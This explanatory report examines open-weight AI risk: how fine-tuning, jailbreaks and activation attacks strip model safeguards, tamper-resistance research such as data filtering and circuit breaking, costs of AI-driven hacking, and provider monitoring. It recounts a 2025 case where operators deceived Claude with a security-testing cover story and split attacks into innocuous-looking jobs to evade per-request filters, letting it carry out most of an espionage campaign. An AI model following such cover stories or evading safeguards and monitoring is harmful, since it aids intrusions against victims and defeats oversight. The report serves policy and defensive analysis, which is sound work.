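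The study covers only two families of models from 2024, whose developers had used fairly basic safeguards. Multiplying accuracy by compliance may overstate the danger if a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. The pattern was similar for chemistry and cybersecurity questions, but picking the right answer about an attack is much easier than carrying one out.

A model with a small safety gap can still be dangerous. The gap may be small because the model knows little that is dangerous, because its safeguards are hard to remove, or because they never did much. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. An attacker would gain little from removing safeguards that already fail to prevent this. The gap also leaves out any skills that an attacker adds,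 so a model can become more dangerous than its score without safeguards indicates.

### Closed models have the same weakness

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that any model customers can fine-tune, including most commercial ones, has the same weakness, so restricting open weights leaves the underlying problem unsolved. Past attacks partly support this. Qi and colleagues' $0.20 attack was on a closed model, and removing the safeguards from the large Llama 2 model cost up to a thousand times as much.

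*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* replies that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that it is irreversible. The prices just mentioned don't support the first claim. The stronger argument is about what the attacker has to get past, and what they have afterwards:

| Method | What the attacker must do | How long it lasts | Who else can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
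| Jailbreaking a closed model | Find wording that gets past the refusals and filters | Until the provider blocks it | Anyone who copies the wording, until then |
| Fine-tuning a closed model through its provider | Get the training data past the provider's checks | Until the provider notices and withdraws the model | Only people who use it through the provider |
| Modifying downloaded weights | Retrain or edit a copy, or find one that somebody else has modified | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Anyone who can download and run it |

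Jailbreaks still work. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update says that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But when it compared two models released six months apart, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that such differences usually come from how much work a company has put into its defences. The article also reports that progress has been slower for open-weight models. A provider that puts more work into its defences can make a jailbreak harder to find, but this doesn't stop somebody who retrains a downloaded copy.

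Someone who wants only one harmful answer may not need to remove a model's safeguards or add skills to it. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when requests gave research as their reason instead of an openly harmful purpose. Among the models with their safeguards intact, the safest were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, so being open or closed didn't determine which models were safest. The difference between open and closed models is larger for an agent that sends hundreds of requests during an attack, because a jailbreak of a closed model has to keep working throughout the attack while the provider can monitor the requests.

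Fine-tuning through a provider is closer to modifying downloaded weights, since it changes the model itself and the attacker doesn't have to find a new wording for every request. The provider can inspect the training data, but this is not a reliable defence. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with nothing openly harmful in them, and training on these broke both models' refusals. Still, the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers, behind its outer safeguards, and the attacker never gets a copy of the weights to pass on.

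People who modify downloaded weights share the results, and others repackage them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Most of the people who made the copies had not made any of the originals, so removing an original usually leaves its copies up. In late 2025, a new tool automated most of the work of making an original, and production rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

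Most of the models in this count are not the most concerning ones. 10a Labs found that 41% had between 3 and 8 billion weights, making them small enough to run on a laptop and far less capable than GLM-5.3.

Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 report that attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Attackers can experiment on their own copy of the open-weight model before trying the attack on the closed one.

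## Attempts to make published weights resist modification

A developer can't stop people from retraining a model it has published, but it can try to make the retraining slower, harder or more expensive. Tamper resistance is the amount of data, computing and skill an attacker needs to undo a safeguard built into the weights. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

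Developers try to make published weights resist modification in two main ways. They can filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Or they can use tamper-resistant training, which means training a finished model further so that later fine-tuning brings back little of what they removed.

### How the two methods work

A developer who filters the data has to decide before training what to leave out:

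1. Choose a topic and collect examples of hazardous documents about it.
2. Search the training data for words that are typical of those documents. This is cheap, even for hundreds of millions of documents.
3. Delete the documents that the search finds, or have a small AI model sort them first and delete only the ones it rates as hazardous.
4. Train the model from scratch on the rest.

Tamper-resistant training starts with a model that already has the knowledge:

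1. Train the model to suppress the knowledge, which is the "unlearning" mentioned earlier.
2. Make a copy and fine-tune it on hazardous material, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how much the copy recovers, then adjust the original's weights so that the same attack would recover less. Train on harmless text as well, so that the model's other abilities survive.
4. Repeat this with many simulated attacks.

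The two methods rely on different assumptions about the attacker:

| Method | Data | Computing | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The attacker will struggle to find good material on the missing topic | The attacker may be able to afford a long training run | The attacker can run fine-tuning, but may not be able to tell good material from bad |
| Tamper-resistant training | The attacker may have good material | The attacker gives up after a limited amount of fine-tuning | The attacker fine-tunes in much the same way as the developer's simulated attacks |

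The assumptions behind tamper-resistant training are hard to rely on once the weights are public, because an attacker can try different settings on their own copy for as long as they like and needs only one to work.

### Tamper-resistant training and its re-tests

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks, as a safeguard that attackers could not easily train away. Qi and colleagues tested it again later that year, in a paper on how to evaluate the durability of such safeguards, and Che and colleagues did so in 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that both teams found TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly. It also made the models write less fluently and perform worse on unrelated tasks.

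A developer can easily overestimate a safeguard of this kind. If the test attacks resemble the ones simulated in training, the model will resist them well, but this doesn't show how well it would resist an attacker who uses other data or a different learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights).

Che and colleagues compared several methods and found that circuit breaking resisted tampering best. As a model processes text, each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. Circuit breaking adds small sets of extra weights at several layers and trains them to leave the activations for harmless text unchanged, but to push those for hazardous text in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that later layers receive nothing useful.

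Researchers can combine this with latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the model's activations in whatever way is most likely to bring out the unwanted answer and train the model not to give it even then. O'Brien and colleagues note that the combination is similar to TAR, except that TAR's simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the activations.

None of these methods has withstood more than the several hundred steps of fine-tuning mentioned earlier. (Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of text.) Durable unlearning was still unsolved in July 2026, when the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) listed it among its research priorities. The Consensus described filtering the training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

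### Deep Ignorance

Most of the evidence for that ranking comes from *Deep Ignorance*, the biology experiment mentioned earlier. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

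To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents. They then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of the documents in the main stage of training passed. The researchers made two versions of the filter:

- The *strong filter* deleted every flagged document: 8.42% of the documents in the main stage, and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used higher-quality text.
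- The *weak filter* did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents and put about half of them back, so that only 4.96% were lost.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the filters removed a lot of harmless text, which could matter more for a model that has to be good at biology.

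Always picking the longest of the four answers on WMDP-Bio gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 biology documents twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models learned some of the material but still performed well below the unfiltered model at the end. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training, though this doesn't mean they were ten times safer.

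The effects of filtering also lasted through ordinary fine-tuning. After the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models showed no more knowledge of biological threats than before, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, unless the records contain it.

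The filtered models were vulnerable to one attack, in which the researchers manipulated the activations directly instead of the weights. It raised scores on the ordinary multiple-choice questions by a surprising amount but failed on the harder version, so it may have made the models better at guessing without giving them any knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats to hinder attackers. This didn't work, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded biological was enough to help the models guess.

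### What it would cost an attacker

O'Brien and colleagues say in the version of the paper published at a 2026 conference that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a lot in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 if each chip rented for $4 an hour.

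The training material may cost far more. The researchers reused the documents they had built the filter with, so their attack targeted exactly what the model was missing. A real attacker would have to put together their own set. Creating the WMDP documents and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and substantial help from experts. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect than the fairly harmless substitutes in WMDP. But only the first group has to pay for the collection, because it can publish the documents or the retrained model for others to use.

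The experiment has other limits. The models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't train them to follow instructions or work as agents. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and answering those is very different from helping someone in a laboratory. Casper and colleagues add that nobody knows whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. A developer may not find out that the filter missed too much until the end of an expensive training run.

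Results from other models are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues, who found one version of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Casper's group thinks success may depend on the details of the filter, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it, so it is hard to tell why the filtering failed.

### Putting the missing information in the prompt

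A model can use information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 summaries of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each one. The questions were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the summary. When the researchers included the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well, like the unfiltered one.

This is a serious weakness if the model can search the web, because it can look up what it never learned. The researchers point out that the attacker could do the same search without the model, so the model may not add much. That is more reassuring for a single fact than for a long task, where a model that reads and combines fifty papers could still save the attacker a lot of work.

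Models with both filtering and circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes the topic, wherever the information comes from. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the summaries, every combination of defences failed. This attack required good training data, two chips for less than a day and a relevant document.

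The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter hazardous biology out of the model, keep that information in a separate database, and let only trusted users' requests draw on it. With published weights, anyone can connect the model to any database.

### Filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour

Filtering toxic and other harmful text out of training data doesn't reliably make a model better behaved. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered this way, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes than unfiltered models. Some earlier work had found that filtered models were easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model has to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it.

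O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in how much a model needs to know. A model needs no particular facts to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request, but explaining how to modify a virus requires precise facts that appear in only a small share of the training documents, which a filter can remove. So a filter can't replace refusal training, which is fragile because it leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues similarly read the evidence as showing that filtering works when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets general tendencies or very narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it works for hacking, where the harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined.

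### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most prominent attempt so far to filter hacking skill out of a large open-weight model. Moonshot described the attempt in the model's launch post, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes it in detail.

Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks successfully. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

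To see what difference this made, Moonshot used a test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as Node.js and the core of Linux, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Moonshot also ran the test on a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the data removal, on the older Kimi K3, and on a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek, whose score Constantin reports:

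| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test had 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data left in | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

With the data removed, K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 percentage points over K3. It would have gained 57.2 points with the data left in, so the removal reduced the improvement by 9.5 points, or only about a sixth.

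Even that may overstate the effect. Neither Maier nor Constantin gives the number of tasks in the test, but all four percentages exactly match scores on a test with 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If there were 21, the whole difference would be two tasks, and two versions of a model trained on identical data could easily differ by that much.

Outsiders can't settle this because Moonshot designed the test for its own use and, as Maier notes, nobody outside the company can check the comparison with closed models. But developers rarely report a with-and-without comparison, and Maier suggests that others could be asked to do the same.

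More importantly, Maier and Constantin mention no test of whether fine-tuning restores the skill. The score of 81.0% shows what the model can do as released but doesn't measure tamper resistance, the main achievement of *Deep Ignorance*. Outsiders could now run such a test, since TechNode reported on November 5 that the weights were on Hugging Face, but fine-tuning a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes a lot of hardware.

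There is reason to expect K3.1 Pro to resist modification less than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and removed security material only from the data for the later stages. K3.1 Pro therefore retained whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and an attacker may only need to build on that.

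According to Maier, Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep its open weights from exceeding what available models could already do in hacking. The company said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The UK AI Security Institute found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the released model matched a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks. That result is compatible with Moonshot's claim that the model trailed the frontier, but it also shows that the model kept a lot of hacking skill after the removal.

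### Why hacking may be harder to filter than biology

K3.1 Pro's results are consistent with an argument that filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. The argument remains unconfirmed because nobody has published a study like *Deep Ignorance* for hacking.

Hazardous biology is a fairly separate body of facts. A model can be good at history, law and most of science without knowing which mutations help a virus spread through the air. Hacking, by contrast, consists largely of ordinary programming skills. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how a program uses memory, notice where the programmer made a mistake, and keep trying until something works. Fixing bugs takes the same skills. A developer who removed everything that helps with hacking would make the model bad at programming, which is one of the main things people pay to use models for.

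An attacker would also find it easier to replace missing material about hacking than about biology. Security researchers publish descriptions of flaws and often working exploits, and the code of much of the affected software is public. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so the attacker can let the model practise and reward it for success, without paying experts to write examples. In biology, the equivalent check is a laboratory experiment. O'Brien and colleagues saw the cost of data as the best hope for filtering, but it would therefore probably protect a model much less against hackers.

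The prompt is a problem here as well, because an attacker can use it to give the model the source code and a description of the flaw, much as Moonshot's test does. The model then mostly needs skill at working with code.

Moonshot's numbers are the best direct evidence for the argument. K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement over K3 even without the security data, which suggests that the improvement came from general training in programming and working as an agent. But Moonshot started filtering late and may have missed some of the security material. A stricter filter, applied from the beginning of pretraining, might have reduced the improvement much more.

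There is also some evidence on the other side, from K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model was weak at exploits because Moonshot had trained it partly on answers from Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so K3 could have picked up Claude's general abilities without its deeper hacking skills. If this is right, a model can be good at programming and still bad at exploits because of what was missing from its training data. But The Decoder offers this only as a possible explanation, and the weakness didn't last. Three months later, Moonshot had trained the same model to solve 81.0% of its exploit tasks, after removing the security data it could find.

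## What repeated use costs

Moonshot's exploit test gave Kimi K3.1 Pro three attempts at each task. Someone with a copy of the weights can make three hundred, and people sometimes say the extra attempts have "zero marginal cost". Marginal cost is the cost of one more run, excluding what the user has already spent.

The user of an open-weight model owes the developer nothing, but somebody still has to pay for the chips and electricity to run it. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that people can run open-weight models "only at the cost of compute".

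### Fixed and running costs

The cost of a run has two parts:

cost per run = fixed cost ÷ number of runs + running cost

The fixed cost is what the user pays however much they use the model, such as the price of a machine. The running cost is mostly electricity. Suppose a machine costs $20,000 and each run uses $2 of electricity. Someone who makes ten runs pays an average of $2,002 per run, and someone who makes 10,000 pays $4. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more run, is $2 for both, but it excludes the price of the machine, which is nearly all of what the first person spent.

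*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) splits the cost the same way and assumes a business uses its machines eight hours a day, 20 days a month. An attacker's agents can run day and night, all month, which would spread the price of the hardware over about four and a half times as many hours.

The running cost of a small model is close to zero. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts it at $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens on consumer graphics cards, or at most 50 cents for 100 million tokens. But someone who bought an RTX 5090 to avoid paying for an API would need 8,772 days, or 24 years, to recover the price of the card at a million tokens a day, and about 292 days at 30 million. These figures are for models with 8 to 27 billion weights, which are far smaller than GLM-5.3.

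People who run the largest models often rent the chips, so they have almost no fixed cost. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which sets out a cost model for corporate security teams, treats self-hosting as a recurring expense equal to the number of chips times the hourly price times the hours rented. Renters pay even for hours when the model is idle.

### Why a busy server is cheaper

Idle time makes a very large difference to the cost, as Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, found by measuring the same chips under different loads. The calculation is:

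cost per million output tokens = hourly price of the chips × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × output tokens per second)

In one test, Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, ran on two H100 chips that together cost $13.96 an hour. With one request arriving per second, it produced about 254 tokens a second at $15.25 per million tokens, which was more expensive than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model. With 25 requests a second, the cost fell to $0.87 per million tokens. At low load, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, but a busy server can process many requests together and waste less of that time. The lowest cost for any of the three models tested was $0.21 per million tokens.

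An attacker with a single agent is at the expensive end of this range, because the agent sends one request at a time and waits while its commands run. A server with eight chips, each rented for $4 an hour, should be enough to run the 8-bit version of GLM-5.3. A ten-hour run costs $320 if one agent has the server to itself, or $32 per agent if ten share it without slowing one another down. These are round numbers for illustration, and Patil's models were much smaller, but the pattern should be similar. Private hosting makes most sense for someone who attacks many targets at once. For a single attack, a hosted API is probably cheaper, but the attacker needs an account and the provider may keep a log.

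### What hosted models cost

AISI's July study compared open-weight and closed models at the prices their developers advertise. It looked at the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range, and at the cost per task on exercises that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed ÷ open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range run | Claude Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
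| Range run | Claude Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| Task both always solved | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Task both always solved | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

The prices for range runs cover a fixed number of tokens, however far the model gets. The prices per task are a fairer comparison because both models completed the tasks, although tasks that both models always solve are probably the easier ones. AISI also notes that it ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so the real computing cost may differ from the advertised prices.

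The $9 difference per task between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 would hardly matter to a criminal who runs one task, but it adds up to about $90,000 over 10,000 tasks.

The two open-weight models also have very different prices, so publishing the weights doesn't by itself make a model cheap to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison points out that this is the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Any company with enough chips could host K3.1 Pro and undercut Moonshot, but Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* lists the same price as Moonshot's. Closed models get cheaper too. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) notes that a million output tokens from OpenAI's o1 cost $60 in January 2025, while the newer o3 cost $8 five months later.

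### The cost of a success

A model that usually fails can still be cheap to attack with, if the attacker needs to succeed only once. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, proposes a measure that takes this into account:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

In one of Irregular's tests, a leading model had to exploit a program that used encryption incorrectly. It succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but a run cost $3.81, so each success cost about $224 on average. In another test, it had to move between machines and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at $965 per success.

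The successful runs in the second test cost $7.15 each, while the average for all runs was $40.18. A successful run ends when the model reaches the goal, but a failed one can continue until it hits the limit. Counting only the successful runs would put the cost of the attack at $7.15, less than a hundredth of the real cost once failed runs are included.

The same issue affects a widely reported figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December 2026, AISI put the cost of each successful attack at about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes it as API spending per successful run, which means that it leaves out the failures. It may also average over successes on two different ranges. K3.1 Pro finished one of them, a small corporate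 network called Doing Life, in three of ten attempts. If the failed runs cost as much as the successful ones, the cost per success was:

$42 ÷ 0.3 = $140

The failed runs may well have cost more. Each attempt had a budget of 200 million tokens, and a failed run could use all of it. Artificial Analysis lists a 90% discount on input that the provider has recently processed. Most of an agent's input usually qualifies, because the agent resends its whole history at every step. Leaving aside output tokens, a run that used the full budget would cost $40 if the discount applied to all of its input and $400 if it applied to none of it. Three successes at $42 each and seven full-budget failures would therefore cost between $135 and $975 per success.

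Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, or $64 to $630 per success at $42 a run. On a harder version of the range, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, which gives $420 per success by the same simple calculation. Martin notes that AISI gave no comparable figure for Claude Mythos 5, so these tests can't show whether the open-weight model made the attack cheaper.

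### What cheap retries change

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of working, and the attempts don't affect one another, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At a success rate of 30%, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. At 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance, and if each attempt costs a dollar, almost anyone can afford the $300 total.

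The search for unknown flaws already relies on repeated attempts. According to lucavauda in *Failure got cheap*, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in a search of 1,000 attempts that cost less than $20,000 in total. That is an average of less than $20 per attempt.

Low costs also let an attacker target more people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) studied AI-written scam messages that draw on what each target has posted on social media. Each email cost $0.002 to $0.004 to write, so personalized emails to 100,000 people would cost $200 to $400. The estimate uses prices for GPT-4o, which is a closed model. The emails are cheap to write with either an open or a closed model, but a closed model's provider might notice someone writing 100,000 of them.

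Retries can also partly make up for a lack of skill. A beginner who doesn't know which approach to try first, as an expert often would, can let the model try all of them. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could gain from extra computing power, without outside knowledge or a stronger model. They used an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a mid-sized open-weight model, and tried five ways to improve it, including repeating the tasks, allowing more steps per attempt and training the model on its own successful solutions. With eight hours on one H100 chip, or about $56 at the price Patil used, they could raise the agent's score by more than 40% on exercises from a hacking competition for high-school students.

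Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, expects the number of tokens organisations can spend to become the limit on how much hacking they can do. This requires, among other things, an agent that has suitable tools and can search for a solution without human help, which takes some skill to set up. Irregular points out that an unsophisticated attacker whose agent is worse than the evaluators' will pay more per success, while a sophisticated one with better tools may pay less.

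### When another attempt doesn't help

The formula for repeated attempts stops working when the failures share a cause. Suppose a model can always break into 30% of company networks and never into the other 70%. Its success rate is 30%, but trying again on a network where it has failed won't help. The attacker has to move on to another company, which is a minor inconvenience for a criminal who will rob anybody but stops someone who wants one company's secrets.

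If a model never succeeds at a task, there is no cost per success to calculate. NIST, the US standards agency, tested whether Kimi K3 could write exploits that let an attacker run any code they liked on the target. It succeeded in none of 41 samples, while the most capable models averaged 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that in an earlier set of tests, GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of a challenge but never solved one. Irregular suggests that testers report how much they spent before they stopped, because a task that a model can't solve for $10,000 is very different from one that the testers gave up on after $2.

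Retries don't always help, and Wei and colleagues found that each extra attempt added less than the one before. Allowing more steps within an attempt also had diminishing returns. Some agents got stuck repeating the same command.

A failed attempt can also change the target. Wei and colleagues give the examples of a login page that locks an account after several wrong guesses and a website that blocks the attacker's address. The attacker can't undo these changes and start again, whereas someone studying a program on their own computer can restore it after each failure and try as often as they like. An attacker may be able to build a copy of the target's system, practise on it, and attack the real one only when the method works. With a downloaded model, the attacker can do this practice privately and at little cost.

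Detection limits an attacker's chance of success, however much they spend. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time, and half of the failures alert the defenders, who then close the hole. Each attempt has a 30% chance of success and a 35% chance of ending the campaign, so the chance of ever getting in is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.35), or about 46%. Irregular adds that a government's hackers may also face legal or political trouble if caught, so they need a method that is very likely to work within a few attempts. The $140 estimate for K3.1 Pro doesn't include these risks because, as Faisal notes, AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

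### Savings for defenders and researchers

Defenders can make the same cheap attempts, often more easily than attackers. A company looking for flaws in its own software already has the source code, can reset its test machines, and doesn't risk getting caught. Researchers can repeat an experiment hundreds of times without paying a provider for each run. A security team that checks alerts around the clock may also keep a private server busy enough to make each run cheap, which a criminal with an occasional target can't do.

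Defenders have to deal with everything that comes in, while attackers choose how many attempts to make. The cost model in *From Hype to ROI* adds up the token costs of every security event. A company that gets 10,000 alerts a day and spends two cents on each would pay $73,000 a year, even if nearly all of the alerts were harmless.

Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* contrasts DeepSeek V4-Pro's cost of $0.28 per solved task with about $35,000 a year for one unit of Microsoft's AI security service, running continuously. The article acknowledges that these are different kinds of cost. The first is the price of one solved task, and the second pays for capacity whether or not anyone uses it. Microsoft also gives customers with its most expensive licences some of that capacity at no extra charge. The comparison illustrates that defenders have to pay even when there are no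 attacks, but it greatly exaggerates the attacker's advantage.

### Costs that the model doesn't lower

A cheaper model reduces only the cost of the work the model does. The attacker already has access to the network in the ranges from AISI's July study and in the standard version of Doing Life, so the prices leave out the cost of getting in, for example by buying a stolen password or tricking an employee. A ransomware gang also needs servers that the police can't easily trace, someone to negotiate with the victim, and a way to launder the payment.

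If an attack costs $5,000 and $140 of that goes to the model, a free model would save the attacker less than 3%. The model's price matters much more when the model does almost all of the work, as it can when an attacker searches public code for flaws or writes scam emails.

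## What is lost when no provider monitors use

Someone who writes 100,000 scam emails with a closed model sends every request to the provider's servers, where software can check it and an investigator can read it later. With a downloaded model, the requests can stay on the user's own machine. How much is lost depends on how much misuse providers catch, and most of the evidence on that comes from the providers themselves.

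### What a provider does

Monitoring a closed model involves roughly six steps:

1. *Screening.* Classifiers, which are usually small AI models, check requests and answers as they pass through. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft, according to Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*.
2. *Linking requests to an account.* An account comes with an email address, an internet address and often a payment card. Investigators can use these to connect accounts that look unrelated.
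3. *Finding patterns across sessions.* Asking how to list the users on a server is ordinary. It looks different if the same account asked for help hiding a program from antivirus software the day before.
4. *Limiting or banning users.* The provider can close one account or everything it can link to the same group.
5. *Checking identity.* Anthropic can make suspicious users prove who they are. It also has a Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who defend networks do work that its filters might otherwise stop.
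6. *Warning others.* The provider can tell victims, the authorities and other AI companies what it found.

The third step matters most for hacking. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The typical account had used Claude for 16 different attack techniques. The group with the highest possible risk score had used it for 30, but so had some accounts Anthropic considered low-risk. Unlike those accounts, the group had built software to chain the techniques together, so that Claude could carry out one after another with little human help. A filter that looks at one request at a time would miss this chaining.

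### An espionage campaign in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes that group. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and concluded that the Chinese state was sponsoring it. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

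The group's software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity companies and were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, at times performing several operations a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator needed only two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

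The cover story worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually alerted Anthropic. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Claude had copied password records out of a database, created a hidden account so the group could get back in, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them, but it couldn't recover the stolen data or lock the intruders out of the victims' systems. The warning gave the victims a chance to lock the intruders out themselves.

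It is unclear how much Anthropic prevented, because the company doesn't say how long the group had been active before mid-September, and some of the attacks may have failed for other reasons. For example, Claude often reported finding passwords that didn't work, which slowed the group down.

If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, each victim would have had to detect the intrusion on its own, and probably nobody outside the group would have had the list of targets.

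### What providers caught in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In some of them, monitoring worked early. A French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and Anthropic banned it before the sites had built a real audience. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical.

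In other cases the bans came late. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for demanding payment for stolen data, had already stolen more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. A lone French-speaking hacktivist had already broken into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected to European politics.

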